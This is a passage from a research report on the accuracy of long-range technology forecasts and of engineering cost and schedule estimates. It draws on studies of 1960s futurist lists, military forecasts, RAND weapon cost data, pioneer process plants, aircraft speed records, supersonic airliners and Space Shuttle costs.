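| Human hibernation for hours or days | Worst four | Brief cooling during surgery | Wholly new |
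| Human hibernation for months or years | Worst four | Nothing similar | Wholly new |

All four of the best forecasts extended something that already worked, but so did two of the worst. In 1962 American engineers used a buried nuclear explosive to dig a crater about 100 metres deep. Soviet engineers later set off more than a hundred nuclear charges for mining, gas storage and similar jobs, continuing until 1988. The explosives worked as Kahn and Wiener expected, but few people would accept the radioactive contamination. The missile defence forecast might have been more accurate if it had not specified that the defence would be inexpensive.

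Some of computing's advantage may come from how the forecasts were worded. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", for example, includes no figure that could prove it wrong. According to Muehlhauser, the judges differed greatly over how many of the 100 forecasts had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded ones, such as satellite broadcasts, and least about ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". He also notes that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely each innovation was, so we can't tell which forecasts were obvious at the time.

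The overall result seems fairly solid, though. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, assessed the same list and judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to come true, and he supports this reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. The odds they offered on those correspond to chances between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given each item on the main list more than 83 per cent. If they gave each one 92 per cent, their Brier score was about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50 per cent. They put business computers and human hibernation on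 the same "very likely" list, so they don't seem to have known which of their forecasts deserved more trust.

### Vehicles and sensors

Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military forecasts for 2020. They assessed 81 statements from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. One source was an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Another, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, supplied 33 of the statements. Ten senior US Army scientists marked the forecasts in their own fields, and each statement received at least four marks. Where the marks differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing one, giving special weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

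| Category | Example of a forecast | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar that sees under jungle canopy | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | A drone that jams enemy signals | 0.94 |
| Command and control | A commander clicks on an icon to see drone video | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | A precision-guided mortar round | 0.75 |
| Protection | A uniform that keeps out chemical agents | 0.67 |
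| Vehicles and aircraft | A tank that operates without a crew | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | An aircraft laser that destroys other aircraft | 0.50 |

The first three categories, which mainly concern information, averaged 0.87. The other four, which mainly concern physical effects, averaged 0.65. If a half mark counts as success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculate that chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 200. If success requires more than a half mark, the numbers fall to 32 and 27, and chance would produce the gap about one time in 29.

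Those odds are probably too favourable, because the calculation treats every forecast as a separate test. Several of the command forecasts describe much the same thing, a shared digital map of the battlefield that updates itself, so they all came true once somebody had built one.

The gap is still hard to reconcile with the idea that extensions of existing technologies are easier to predict. Armies had used tanks since 1916 and lorries for even longer. If a long history were enough to make a technology predictable, forecasts about vehicles should have been among the most accurate.

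But some forecasts were much more ambitious than others, which the categories don't show. The forecasts about vehicles and aircraft included an armoured exoskeleton and a combat vehicle that moves without touching the ground. Some of the information forecasts were very safe. O'Hanlon predicted that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. He also predicted that satellites and radar aircraft would track enemy forces, which American radar aircraft had already done in the 1991 Gulf War.

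The judges could also be strict about details. Two sources predicted a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, which let it take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. The American V-22 first flew in 1989 and entered service in 2007, yet six of the seven judges gave this forecast a half mark and the other gave it zero. They may have reasoned that the V-22 doesn't count as a combat aircraft because it mainly carries troops and supplies.

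Some of the physical forecasts also contradicted each other. O'Hanlon predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons or electromagnetic guns, while other sources predicted that aircraft would carry both. At most one forecast in each pair could be right. Leaving out all four would raise the physical average only to between 0.67 and 0.72, so the contradictions explain little of the gap.

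Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that concerned only naval or air operations because they and their judges specialised in ground warfare. Their results therefore don't cover submarines or fighter aircraft, which people often use as examples of predictable machines. They published in 2018, so the judges scored the forecasts at least two years early, and a forecast of a machine that arrived in 2019 counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious". They suspect it reflects the nature and maturity of the technologies, but did not test this.

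### How the rules change the score

Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 looks far better than the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts more than ten years ahead. Much of this difference could come from how the two studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if the machine appeared at any time up to 2020, while Fye and colleagues also marked a forecast wrong if the machine arrived too early.

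For example, one of Kott and Perconti's sources predicted in 1996 that drones would be delivering weapons by 2020. American forces first used armed drones in combat in 2001. The forecast is a success under Kott and Perconti's rule but a failure under the other, which allows a margin of about seven years for a 24-year horizon. Armed drones had to arrive between 2013 and 2027 to meet that rule, and they arrived twelve years before 2013.

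*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the stricter rule to forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The forecasts covered technology, population and economics, and all were made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team found enough evidence to check 435 of the 761 usable forecasts. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for population and 18 per cent for economics.

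The rule led to some odd failures. In 1964, a panel of experts predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. Soldiers had carried the bazooka, which fits that description, since 1942, so the forecast counted as 42 years off. The researchers suspected they had misread the forecast and later removed it from their statistical tests as an outlier.

Mullins also found that a longer horizon did not reduce accuracy. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34 per cent of the time, those for 11 to 20 years 33 per cent, and those for more than 20 years 36 per cent. This seems to contradict Fye and colleagues, but the margin for error grows with the horizon, so a long-range forecast is more likely to be right by luck.

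Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed. At a horizon of t years, the event can happen in the predicted year or within 0.3t years on either side of it, a window of about 1 + 0.6t years. Mullins assumed that events fall at random within a 59-year period:

chance of a lucky success = (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59

This gives guesses a success rate of 12 per cent for a ten-year forecast and 32 per cent for a thirty-year one. The ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would, while forecasts for about thirty years ahead did little better than guesses. Long horizons seem to make forecasting harder, though this isn't apparent from the success rates alone.

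Forecasters who assess their own forecasts tend to report higher accuracy. Hines gives about 67 per cent for himself and his colleagues, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent. Hines's *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an interim check on 107 forecasts for 2025, included "coming soon" among its possible ratings. The first forecast on the list, that movement towards a "totally managed environment" would be "substantially advanced", is vague enough that a sympathetic judge could rate it correct in almost any year.

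### Is it the trend or the age?

Albright thinks forecasts about computing succeeded because people in 1967 could already see that computers were getting steadily cheaper and more capable. If he is right, a technology's age matters less than whether someone has measured a steady trend in its progress.

Fye and colleagues found that seven attributes made no significant difference to forecast accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists them as the field, the technology's maturity and complexity, the type of prediction, the type of publication, where the forecast came from and which region it concerned. Maturity is close to what people mean by an existing technology, so this finding is the closest thing to a direct test of whether age matters. However, forecasters who used numerical methods did better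 than those who relied on judgement.

This is moderate evidence for Albright's explanation. Maturity could still have had an effect too small to detect in a few hundred forecasts, or the use of numerical trends could have hidden it, since they are available only for technologies with a record. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why. In a larger analysis in 2012, researchers verified 1,055 forecasts. According to New Space Economy, those based on numerical trends were again more accurate, but the researchers could not build a model from the forecasts' attributes that predicted which ones would succeed.

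Two NASA reports from the 1970s allow a comparison within spaceflight. *Outlook for Space* used numerical trends, and Mullins found that 68 per cent of its 28 verified forecasts succeeded. *A Forecast of Space Technology* described trends without relying on numbers, and 41 per cent of its 37 verified forecasts succeeded. Spaceflight was about equally old when both reports were written, so its age can't explain the difference. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. However, the researchers had to interpret every forecast in *Outlook for Space* to some extent before checking it, and generous readings may account for part of its higher score. In the other report, 30 per cent of the forecasts needed no interpretation.

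Expert opinion did worst among the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts, with 16 per cent of its forecasts succeeding. A random guess would have succeeded about 21 per cent of the time, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 panel that predicted the bazooka, so the result may reflect that survey more than experts in general.

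*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own fields than other people, which suggests that knowing an existing technology well does not make it easier to predict. General technical expertise helped only slightly at best. Forecasts of continuity were also no more accurate than forecasts of change. That is surprising if existing technologies are easy to predict, because the simplest forecast about any existing machine is that people will keep using it as they do now.

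Albright's explanation may seem to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's finding that fast-improving technologies are the hardest ones to forecast precisely. The two are compatible, because a forecast that something will be possible by 2000 doesn't require precision. It requires only that the technology pass some threshold in time:

years needed = ln(improvement needed) ÷ yearly rate of improvement

Suppose a forecaster in 1967 predicted that two products would be possible by 2000. The first needed chips to become 100 times better, and the forecaster expected chips to improve at a rate of 0.40 a year. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so this would take about 12 years. If the true rate was only 0.20, it would take 23 years, and the product would still arrive before 2000. The second product, a vehicle, needed batteries to become five times better, at an expected rate of 0.05 a year. This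 would take 32 years, just in time for 2000. If the true rate was 0.04, it would take 40 years and the forecast would fail. The chip forecast would therefore come true despite an error of a factor of two in the rate, whereas an error of only a fifth would make the battery forecast fail.

A forecaster could cancel this advantage by setting much harder targets for fast-improving technologies, but the target in Kahn and Wiener's forecast about business computers was far below what the computers of 2000 could do.

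The same reasoning gives grounds to doubt predictions that a fast-improving technology will fall short. O'Hanlon predicted that networks would not have the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield, but within a few years American troops were watching live drone video on portable receivers.

A measured trend doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, however. Airliners cruised at about 300 km/h in the mid-1930s and about 900 km/h by 1960. Extending that trend would have given about 2,700 km/h by 1985, but ordinary airliners still cruise at about 900. Forecasters in 1967 had decades of figures for both aircraft and computers, but only the trend in computing continued.

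### The technologies nobody listed

All these scores cover only technologies that forecasters chose to predict. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, also looked for technologies that they had overlooked. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked ten emerging technologies in each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, and said they would soon have a "profound impact on the economy". Funk looked up global spending on each, in most cases for 2015.

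He set aside seven of the 40 as too vague to measure. Four of the remaining 33 had annual sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart electricity grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, including quantum wires and T-rays (radiation between microwaves and infrared light).

Funk then listed eight technologies whose markets had passed $10 billion but which the magazine had never picked: smartphones, cloud computing, the Internet of Things, tablet computers, social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable computers. The magazine had therefore picked four of the twelve large markets he found.

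That fraction depends on some debatable choices. Funk compiled his list of missed technologies from the business press and says it is incomplete. He counted distributed storage as a success because it became cloud storage, but counted cloud computing as a miss. Similarly, he recorded wireless sensor networks as a small market, but the Internet of Things, which relies on wireless sensors, as a $130 billion miss. The fraction also depends on when the technologies are judged. Natural language processing had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion in 2015, and has since become the basis of the chatbot industry.

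Most of the missed technologies were not wholly new. A smartphone combined a mobile phone with a small computer, and people could already buy phones with email and web browsers in 2003. Funk dates smartphones from the iPhone in 2007 because he looked for the form that eventually succeeded. The editors overlooked extensions of existing machines while naming more exotic technologies that sold very little. But they were looking for breakthroughs, and may have left out a better phone because it did not seem like a breakthrough. We can't judge from their list how well they would have predicted phones if asked.

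Funk blames the editors' reliance on university researchers, who tend to think of new technologies as coming from new science. He argues that all twelve successful technologies became practical because chips, memory, displays or internet connections were improving quickly. This is close to Albright's explanation, but Funk did not check whether the unsuccessful picks had the same advantage. Several did, including flexible transistors, universal memory and silicon photonics, which all belong to electronics but had not reached $1 billion in sales by 2015.

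Funk's work is unusual in counting misses. Neither he nor anyone else who scored these collections separated forecasts about extensions of existing technologies from forecasts about wholly new ones. Doing so now might not help much, because the collections contain few wholly new technologies. Even the stranger entries on Kott and Perconti's list had predecessors by the 1990s. Researchers had already built laboratory electromagnetic guns, and an American aircraft had used a laser to disable missiles in 1983. General Electric had built a powered exoskeleton in the 1960s, though it never worked properly. The list's average score of 0.76 therefore almost entirely reflects forecasts about extensions of existing technologies.

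## Do engineers misjudge cost and time more when a project is more novel?

Engineers estimate the cost and completion date of nearly every large project before it starts, and project records later show how wrong those estimates were. Researchers can also rank projects by how large an advance each one attempted, but nobody has done this for the collections of long-range forecasts. Project records are therefore the most direct test of whether novelty makes prediction harder.

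### Aircraft and missiles of the 1950s

Marshall and Meckling compared the earliest and latest figures for the production cost of 22 American aircraft and missiles. They divided the latest figure by the earliest to get a cost factor, so an aircraft that engineers expected to cost $10 million but that cost $24 million has a factor of 2.4. Some of the latest figures were still estimates, because the project was unfinished or the government had cancelled it.

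| Type | Number | Mean factor, unadjusted | Mean factor, adjusted | Adjusted cost of a unit estimated at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | $12 million |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | $18 million |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | $34 million |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | $64 million |

One missile had an unadjusted factor of 57.6. Without it, the unadjusted mean for missiles falls to 9.0.

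The adjusted factors allow for inflation and for changes in the number built, and most of the adjustment comes from the number built. When a weapon turns out to be expensive, the government usually buys fewer, and the shorter production run makes each one cost even more. If the average cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, a government that buys a quarter of the planned number will pay about 56 per cent more for each, even if the original estimate was perfect. Two analysts made these adjustments separately from the same records, and for the worst missile one got a factor of 14.7 and the other 6.4. The table uses the first analyst's series. The second analyst's series gives lower means for bombers and missiles, 2.7 and 4.1, but ranks the four types in the same order.

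That order matches how new the technology was. New cargo and tanker aircraft were usually slower and shorter-ranged than existing bombers, and they often used engines already in service. The missiles had to steer themselves with new electronics, many had unfamiliar engines, and the military wanted roughly ten times the performance of anything it had built before.

Technical experts also sorted the 22 projects by the size of the advance. In the first series, the mean factors were 1.3 for small advances, 1.8 for medium ones and 5.0 for large ones; in the second they were 1.4, 1.7 and 3.4. But four of the ten projects with large advances had factors of only 1.0 or 1.1 in the first series. For three of them, the earliest surviving estimate dated from fairly late in the project, when the engineers already knew much more. Without those three, the first-series mean for large advances would be 6.7.

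Cargo aircraft may look more predictable than they were, because the armed forces could buy commercial aircraft instead and so went ahead only with military models that stayed roughly competitive on price. A cargo aircraft on course to cost five times its estimate would probably not have made the list.

Schedules also slipped, though by less than costs. Marshall and Meckling had usable schedule records for ten of the systems, which on average took one and a half times as long as planned and were two years late. The worst took two and a half times as long as planned and was five years late. They report that date estimates, like cost estimates, were more accurate for less ambitious projects, but they don't break the schedule data down by size of technical advance, so the evidence is weaker for time than for cost.

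Performance came much closer to the forecasts than cost and time did. Most of the 22 weapons fell slightly short in some respect, usually reliability, and a few did better than expected. The military penalised contractors more for a weapon that performed badly than for one that was late or expensive, so when engineers ran into trouble, they spent more money or time until the weapon met its specification.

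Marshall and Meckling predicted that the next generation of missiles would have cost factors closer to those of fighters and bombers. *System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971) reports figures for the 1960s that support this prediction. Two versions of the Army's Pershing missile had factors between 1.0 and 1.1, and a new guidance system for the Minuteman missile had a factor of 1.6. This suggests that missile costs had been hard to estimate because missiles were new, although by the 1960s the estimators had also had more practice.

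### Bold projects and early estimates

A bold project usually takes longer than a modest one, and its first estimate often comes earlier, when the design is vague. An early estimate of an ordinary machine might be just as bad. *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction* (Harman and Henrichsen, 1970), another RAND study, tried to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of how far ahead the estimate was made. It used 55 estimates from the 1950s, taken from the same records that Marshall and Meckling had used, and 25 from the 1960s. For each estimate, it recorded the number of months until the first delivery (M) and a rating of the technical advance from 0 to 20 (A).

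The ratings came from a few RAND staff, and the study calls them "at best, crude approximations". Perry and colleagues later described the scale in words. A project rated 2 needs no new knowledge and uses off-the-shelf parts, while one rated 18 has a basically new and radically different design. Their respondents rated the C-5A, a very large cargo aircraft, at about 8 and Concorde at about 18. This report classes Concorde as an extension of existing technology because it was a faster airliner. The ratings therefore measure how big a leap engineers attempted, not whether the machine had a predecessor.

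In the 1950s data, the number of months had a strong effect on the cost factor. After adjusting for it, Harman and Henrichsen could not reliably distinguish the effect of the novelty rating from chance. This seriously weakens the case for explaining Marshall and Meckling's results by novelty alone. But the adjustment may also remove some of novelty's effect, because novel projects run late partly because they are novel.

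The 1960s data gave the opposite result. The rating had a clear effect and the number of months had almost none. For aircraft, one version of the model was:

cost factor = 1.134 × e^(0.0026M + 0.00000014e^A)

Harman and Henrichsen applied the model to an imaginary fighter with an estimated cost of $1 billion, a rating of 12 and a first delivery in 42 months. The months contribute 0.11 to the exponent and the rating 0.02, which gives a factor of 1.29 and a likely cost of $1.29 billion. One standard error in either direction gives a range of $1.13 billion to $1.48 billion. Two other versions of the model gave central estimates of $1.27 billion and $1.52 billion.

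Novelty has a large effect in the formula only near the top of the scale. Raising the fighter's rating from 8 to 12 adds about $30 million to the predicted cost, but raising it from 12 to 14 adds about $200 million. A handful of raters could easily disagree by two points. The steep part of the curve is also based on very little data. Four of the 13 estimates for aircraft concerned a single model, the F-111 fighter-bomber, whose costs doubled by some measures. It was the only aircraft in that group rated well above 10 in the survey that Perry and colleagues published.

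The comparison between the two decades gave a more robust result. The typical cost factor fell from 1.40 to 1.20 in this version of the model, but the study found no sign that estimators had become better at costing a given kind of project. The average rating had fallen from 12.2 to 8.9 and projects had become shorter, so planners seem to have reduced their errors partly by taking on less ambitious projects.

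### Judging novelty after the event

The raters also knew the outcomes of many of the projects. Someone who remembers that an aircraft was late and very expensive may well conclude that its technology must have been advanced. Ratings made this way would show a link between novelty and overruns even if none existed.

Moses (1989), in *Estimating and Controlling the Cost of Extending Technology*, avoided this by calculating novelty from specifications. He combined 17 technical characteristics of 18 American satellites into four measures, then used these to calculate the year in which each satellite would normally have been launched. One satellite launched in 1969 had a design that matched the trend for 1972, so it counted as about three and a half years ahead.

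Each year that a satellite was ahead of the trend was associated with about two extra months of development. Years ahead of the trend and launch year together accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in development time among the 15 satellites with suitable records. They accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in development cost, no more than chance might produce.

These results show that advanced satellites took longer to develop, but not that engineers misjudged how long they would take. Managers may have expected the extra months and planned for them. The method also requires the whole trend up to 1986, so nobody could have calculated the 1969 satellite's score in 1969. But it does let researchers measure an advance without asking people who remember what went wrong.

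### Low bids and private money

The government paid for most of these weapons under cost-plus contracts, which cover the contractor's expenses and add a fee, so a company that bid too low lost little and might win the work. Officers who wanted a weapon had a similar reason to show Congress a low figure. Marshall and Meckling thought these incentives explained much of the optimism in the estimates.

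Low bidding could also make novel projects look less predictable than they are. Officials know roughly what the last cargo aircraft cost, so a contractor can't underbid by much on the next one, but they have no such check on the first missile of its kind. The missile's cost estimate would then be further off even if the engineers privately understood both projects equally well.

Companies that build with their own money have less reason to deceive themselves. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 North American plants for processing chemicals, oil and minerals. Most were pioneer plants, which used some technology for the first time on a commercial scale. The cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Before comparing estimates with final costs, the researchers removed the effects of inflation,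 changed production targets, new regulations, strikes and bad weather.

The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the final cost, so a lower figure means a worse underestimate. The last column gives the range within one standard deviation of the average.

| Estimate | Range the industry expected | Actual average | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, during research | 60–140 | 49 | 27–72 |
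| Second | 70–130 | 62 | 40–85 |
| Third | 80–120 | 78 | 63–92 |
| Fourth | 90–110 | 83 | 71–95 |
| Last, with detailed engineering complete | 95–105 | 93 | 85–101 |

The industry expected its estimates to be too high about as often as too low, but even the last estimates were too low on average. Government contracts can't explain this, though managers inside a company also compete for funds, which could lead them to estimate low.

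Merrow and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a plant's estimated cost that came from steps nobody had used commercially. This measure is far less open to hindsight than a rating out of 20, because it depends on which steps were new and what the estimators expected them to cost. They also controlled for how much site work and engineering the company had done before making the estimate, which addressed the problem of early estimates. Even with that adjustment, each extra 10 percentage points of unproven technology lowered the estimate, as a share of the final cost, by about 3 percentage points.

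The full model can be used to compare plants that differ only in novelty. For an otherwise average plant, estimated at $100 million when the company has done only part of the engineering, the model predicts a final cost of about $118 million if all the technology is proven and $143 million if half the estimated cost is for unproven steps. If the process is also still in the research stage, the prediction rises to $172 million, because site information is less useful when engineers don't yet know exactly what they will build.

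Companies also overestimated how well their plants would work. They usually assumed that a plant would run at 85 to 95 per cent of its design capacity, but the plants averaged about 63 per cent in the seventh to ninth months after starting up. The main causes were new technology and the use of solid materials, which are harder to handle than liquids or gases. Weapon contractors could keep spending until a missile met its specification, but a company whose finished plant fell short often had to accept lower output or pay for major changes.

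All 44 plants had reached operation, so the sample leaves out plants that companies abandoned because the expected cost rose too far. If companies abandon pioneer plants more often for that reason, the sample understates the effect of novelty.

### Changed requirements

A project can also exceed its estimate because the customer changes the requirements. Perry and colleagues examined several large Air Force programmes and attributed about half of the cost growth to changed requirements, a third to technical uncertainty and about 15 per cent to inaccurate costing.

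For process plants, by contrast, Merrow and colleagues found that inflation, changed targets, regulations and other outside events together accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate. Only five of the 40 plants had changed their product or capacity. A company that wants to make a certain plastic usually still wants to make it four years later, whereas an air force may need to change its plans in response to a new enemy radar.

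Changed requirements can be hard to distinguish from technical problems. Marshall and Meckling describe a guidance system that was meant to weigh a few hundred pounds but ended up weighing a ton. If engineers then enlarge the missile to carry it, the estimators can say their estimate was for a different, smaller missile. Marshall and Meckling reject this excuse because the buyer wanted a certain performance by a certain date and didn't care about the original drawings. They believed most errors came from such redesigns and that engineers were fairly good at estimating the cost of a fixed design. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) also list poorly defined designs, later changes and technological innovation as the main sources of error in every type of system they reviewed.

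### Starting with untested parts

Most current comparisons use technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype works in its intended operating conditions, such as in a flying aircraft. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real use. Unlike RAND's ratings, these levels measure how much testing engineers have done, so a very advanced machine can reach level 9 and a modest improvement can start at level 3.

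The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, wants weapon programmes to prove their main technologies before they begin full development. In 2006 it reported that development costs had risen by about 5 per cent on average in programmes that began with mature technologies and by about 35 per cent in those that began with immature ones. This supports the usual assumption that engineers misjudge costs more on novel projects, but the averages don't adjust for other differences between the programmes. A programme that begins with immature technologies is often at an earlier stage in other ways too, so its first cost estimate is also made earlier.

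The advice has been hard to follow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a fast track for programmes that are supposed to finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Nine programmes that started with several immature technologies made limited progress in developing them. Seven of eight programmes still on the track had technologies that needed more work. Among the largest conventional programmes, the average time to deliver a usable weapon has risen to more than 12 years.

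Projects to build familiar machines also run late and over budget. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), GAO found "significant delays" in the programme for the T-7, a jet for training pilots. A year earlier, GAO had reported a $941 million cost increase for a class of oilers, ships that refuel other ships at sea. In 2024 the US Navy said its latest Virginia-class submarines were two to three years late, although shipyards had been building the class for more than twenty years. That same year, the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile programme was 81 per cent above the 2020 figure, mostly because of its launch sites rather than the missile.

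Shortages of skilled workers, weak suppliers and old buildings can make an ordinary project as hard to predict as a novel one. These cases are famous because they went wrong, but they show that engineers can misjudge a project's completion date or cost even after many similar projects.

### Correcting the average error

An estimator can correct a bias, which is an error that tends to go in the same direction by a similar amount. If projects of a certain kind usually cost twice the estimate, a buyer can double the next estimate. Scatter is the variation between projects that remains after this correction.

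In Marshall and Meckling's first series, both increase with the size of the advance. If the estimate for a small advance is $10 million, a buyer who multiplies it by the group's mean factor will expect to pay $13 million. Scaled to the same estimate, the actual costs of the six projects in that group ranged from $10 million to $17 million. For a large advance, multiplying by that group's mean factor gives $50 million, but the scaled costs of the ten projects ranged from $10 million to $147 million. The buyer would no longer be too optimistic on average, but would still have little idea what a particular missile would cost.

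Some of that spread comes from mixing early and late estimates, so better records would reduce it. Perry and colleagues concluded that estimates become "very nearly worthless" when the rating is above 12 and the project lasts more than five years. They also warned against automatically raising every estimate for an advanced weapon, because this would hide the overruns without making the weapons cheaper. If the corrected price looks too high, the buyer might do better to choose a less ambitious design or test the risky part first.

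Errors in cost estimates that look random can turn out to be systematic once someone measures their causes. Among the process plants, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 19 percentage points of the final cost. After Merrow and colleagues allowed for novelty, engineering progress and the other factors in their model, the typical error was about 8 points. But they fitted and checked the model on the same 106 estimates, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be on new cases. They advised companies to build versions from their own past projects, which is difficult for a company whose next plant is unlike anything it has built.

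## When do existing technologies take forecasters by surprise?

Engineers estimate costs more accurately for modest projects than for bold ones, but some of the worst technology forecasts of the past century were about familiar machines. Experts expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but their speeds stopped rising. Rockets stayed expensive for decades before the price of reaching orbit fell by about 85 per cent.

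### The speed of aircraft

The official speed record for aeroplanes was 204 km/h in 1913, 429 km/h in 1923, 709 km/h in 1934 and 976 km/h in 1945. These points lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 26 km/h a year, according to *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, one of a set of case studies in which the research group AI Impacts looks for sudden jumps in technological progress. In 1956 a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 1,323 to 1,822 km/h. From then until 1965 the record rose by about 208 km/h a year.

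The airspeed record has barely risen since 1965. An American SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, only 6 per cent above the 1965 record, and its record still stands. Someone who extended the fast trend from 1965 would have predicted about 16,000 km/h for 2026. Even the slow trend from before 1956 would have given about 4,900 km/h.

Physics explains part of the stall. Pressure waves travel ahead of a slow aircraft and start moving the air out of its way. Near the speed of sound, about 1,060 km/h at cruising height, the waves pile up into shock waves and drag rises steeply. A supersonic aircraft never regains the efficiency of a slower one. Its fuel use follows a simple rule:

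fuel per tonne carried one kilometre ∝ 1 ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency)

A cruising Boeing 747 produced about 17 times as much lift as drag, while Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, produced about 7 times as much. Concorde's engines were more efficient at that speed, at roughly 40 per cent compared with the 747's 30, but it still burned about 1.8 times as much fuel per tonne of aircraft. It also weighed about twice as much per passenger, so it burned three to four times as much fuel per passenger. Flying much faster would have required titanium, because friction with the air heats an aluminium skin until it weakens.

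Air forces had their own reasons to stop. Missiles could reach the fastest bombers, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without a pilot.

### Supersonic airliners

Airlines had good historical reason to expect a supersonic successor to the subsonic jet. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* recounts that passengers had moved to faster aircraft since commercial flying began. Joe Sutter, who directed the engineering of the 747, told FlightGlobal that many people at Boeing and the airlines thought his aircraft had a limited future. He had trouble recruiting staff. Boeing made the main deck wide enough for two freight containers side by side because it expected the 747 to end up carrying cargo.

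| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Douglas airliner at three times the speed of sound by 1970, with a market for hundreds | 1961 | Never built |
| 1,250 supersonic airliners sold between 1972 and 1978 | 1967 | 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s ever built |
| At least 250 of those sales for Concorde | 1967 | 14 went to airlines |
| 300 to 500 advanced supersonic airliners in service by 2010 | About 1980 | None |
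| First flight of Boeing's Sonic Cruiser, just below the speed of sound, in 2006 | 2001 | Cancelled in 2002 |

The Douglas forecast comes from AirVectors, and FlightGlobal reports the two from 1967 and the one from 2001. The forecast for 2010 is from *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. The study deserves more credit than the table suggests, because it also included a scenario in which nobody built another supersonic airliner. But it gave no probabilities, and much of its market analysis came from the companies that hoped to build the aircraft.

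Engineers predicted Concorde's performance fairly well, but forecasters misjudged how many people would pay to fly on it. It carried passengers across the Atlantic at the promised speed from 1976 until 2003. Earlier gains in speed had generally made seats cheaper too, since a jet could make more trips than a propeller aircraft in the same time. Concorde passengers had to pay heavily for the extra speed. Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts* puts a return ticket at $12,000 or more. Oil prices had also roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. Air France and British Airways took seven aircraft each, for far less than the official price.

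Noise ruled out most of the remaining market for civil supersonic flight. A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that sweeps along the ground beneath it, and in the 1960s shock waves from military jets broke windows. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and proposed lifting the ban only in June 2026 (Novak, 2026, *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*). That month NASA's X-59, which is designed to soften the sonic boom, first reached its target speed and altitude (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*).

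Forecasts of the next supersonic airliner are slipping too. The American company Boom had aimed for 2029 with its Overture, but United Airlines CEO Scott Kirby said in October that it would take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

Forecasters underestimated ordinary air travel during the same period. In 1957, domestic air traffic in the United States was double what one American public agency had forecast in 1950. Aviation's existing record was therefore a poor guide to both speed and traffic, with forecasters overestimating the first and underestimating the second.

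### The cost of reaching orbit

In 1972 NASA told Congress that a flight of the planned Space Shuttle would cost about $10.5 million, or roughly $57 million in 2010 dollars. That came to about $1,900 a kilogram with a full load of 29.5 tonnes. The Shuttle extended existing technology, since rockets had been carrying people and satellites into orbit for over a decade, but NASA planned to save money by reusing the spacecraft.

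The Space Shuttle's 135 flights between 1981 and 2011 cost about $1.5 billion each, including development. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that this came to $54,500 a kilogram. Comparing these figures with NASA's original promise is harsh, because the promise left out development. But NASA's later figure for a single mission, about $450 million, was still eight times what it had promised.

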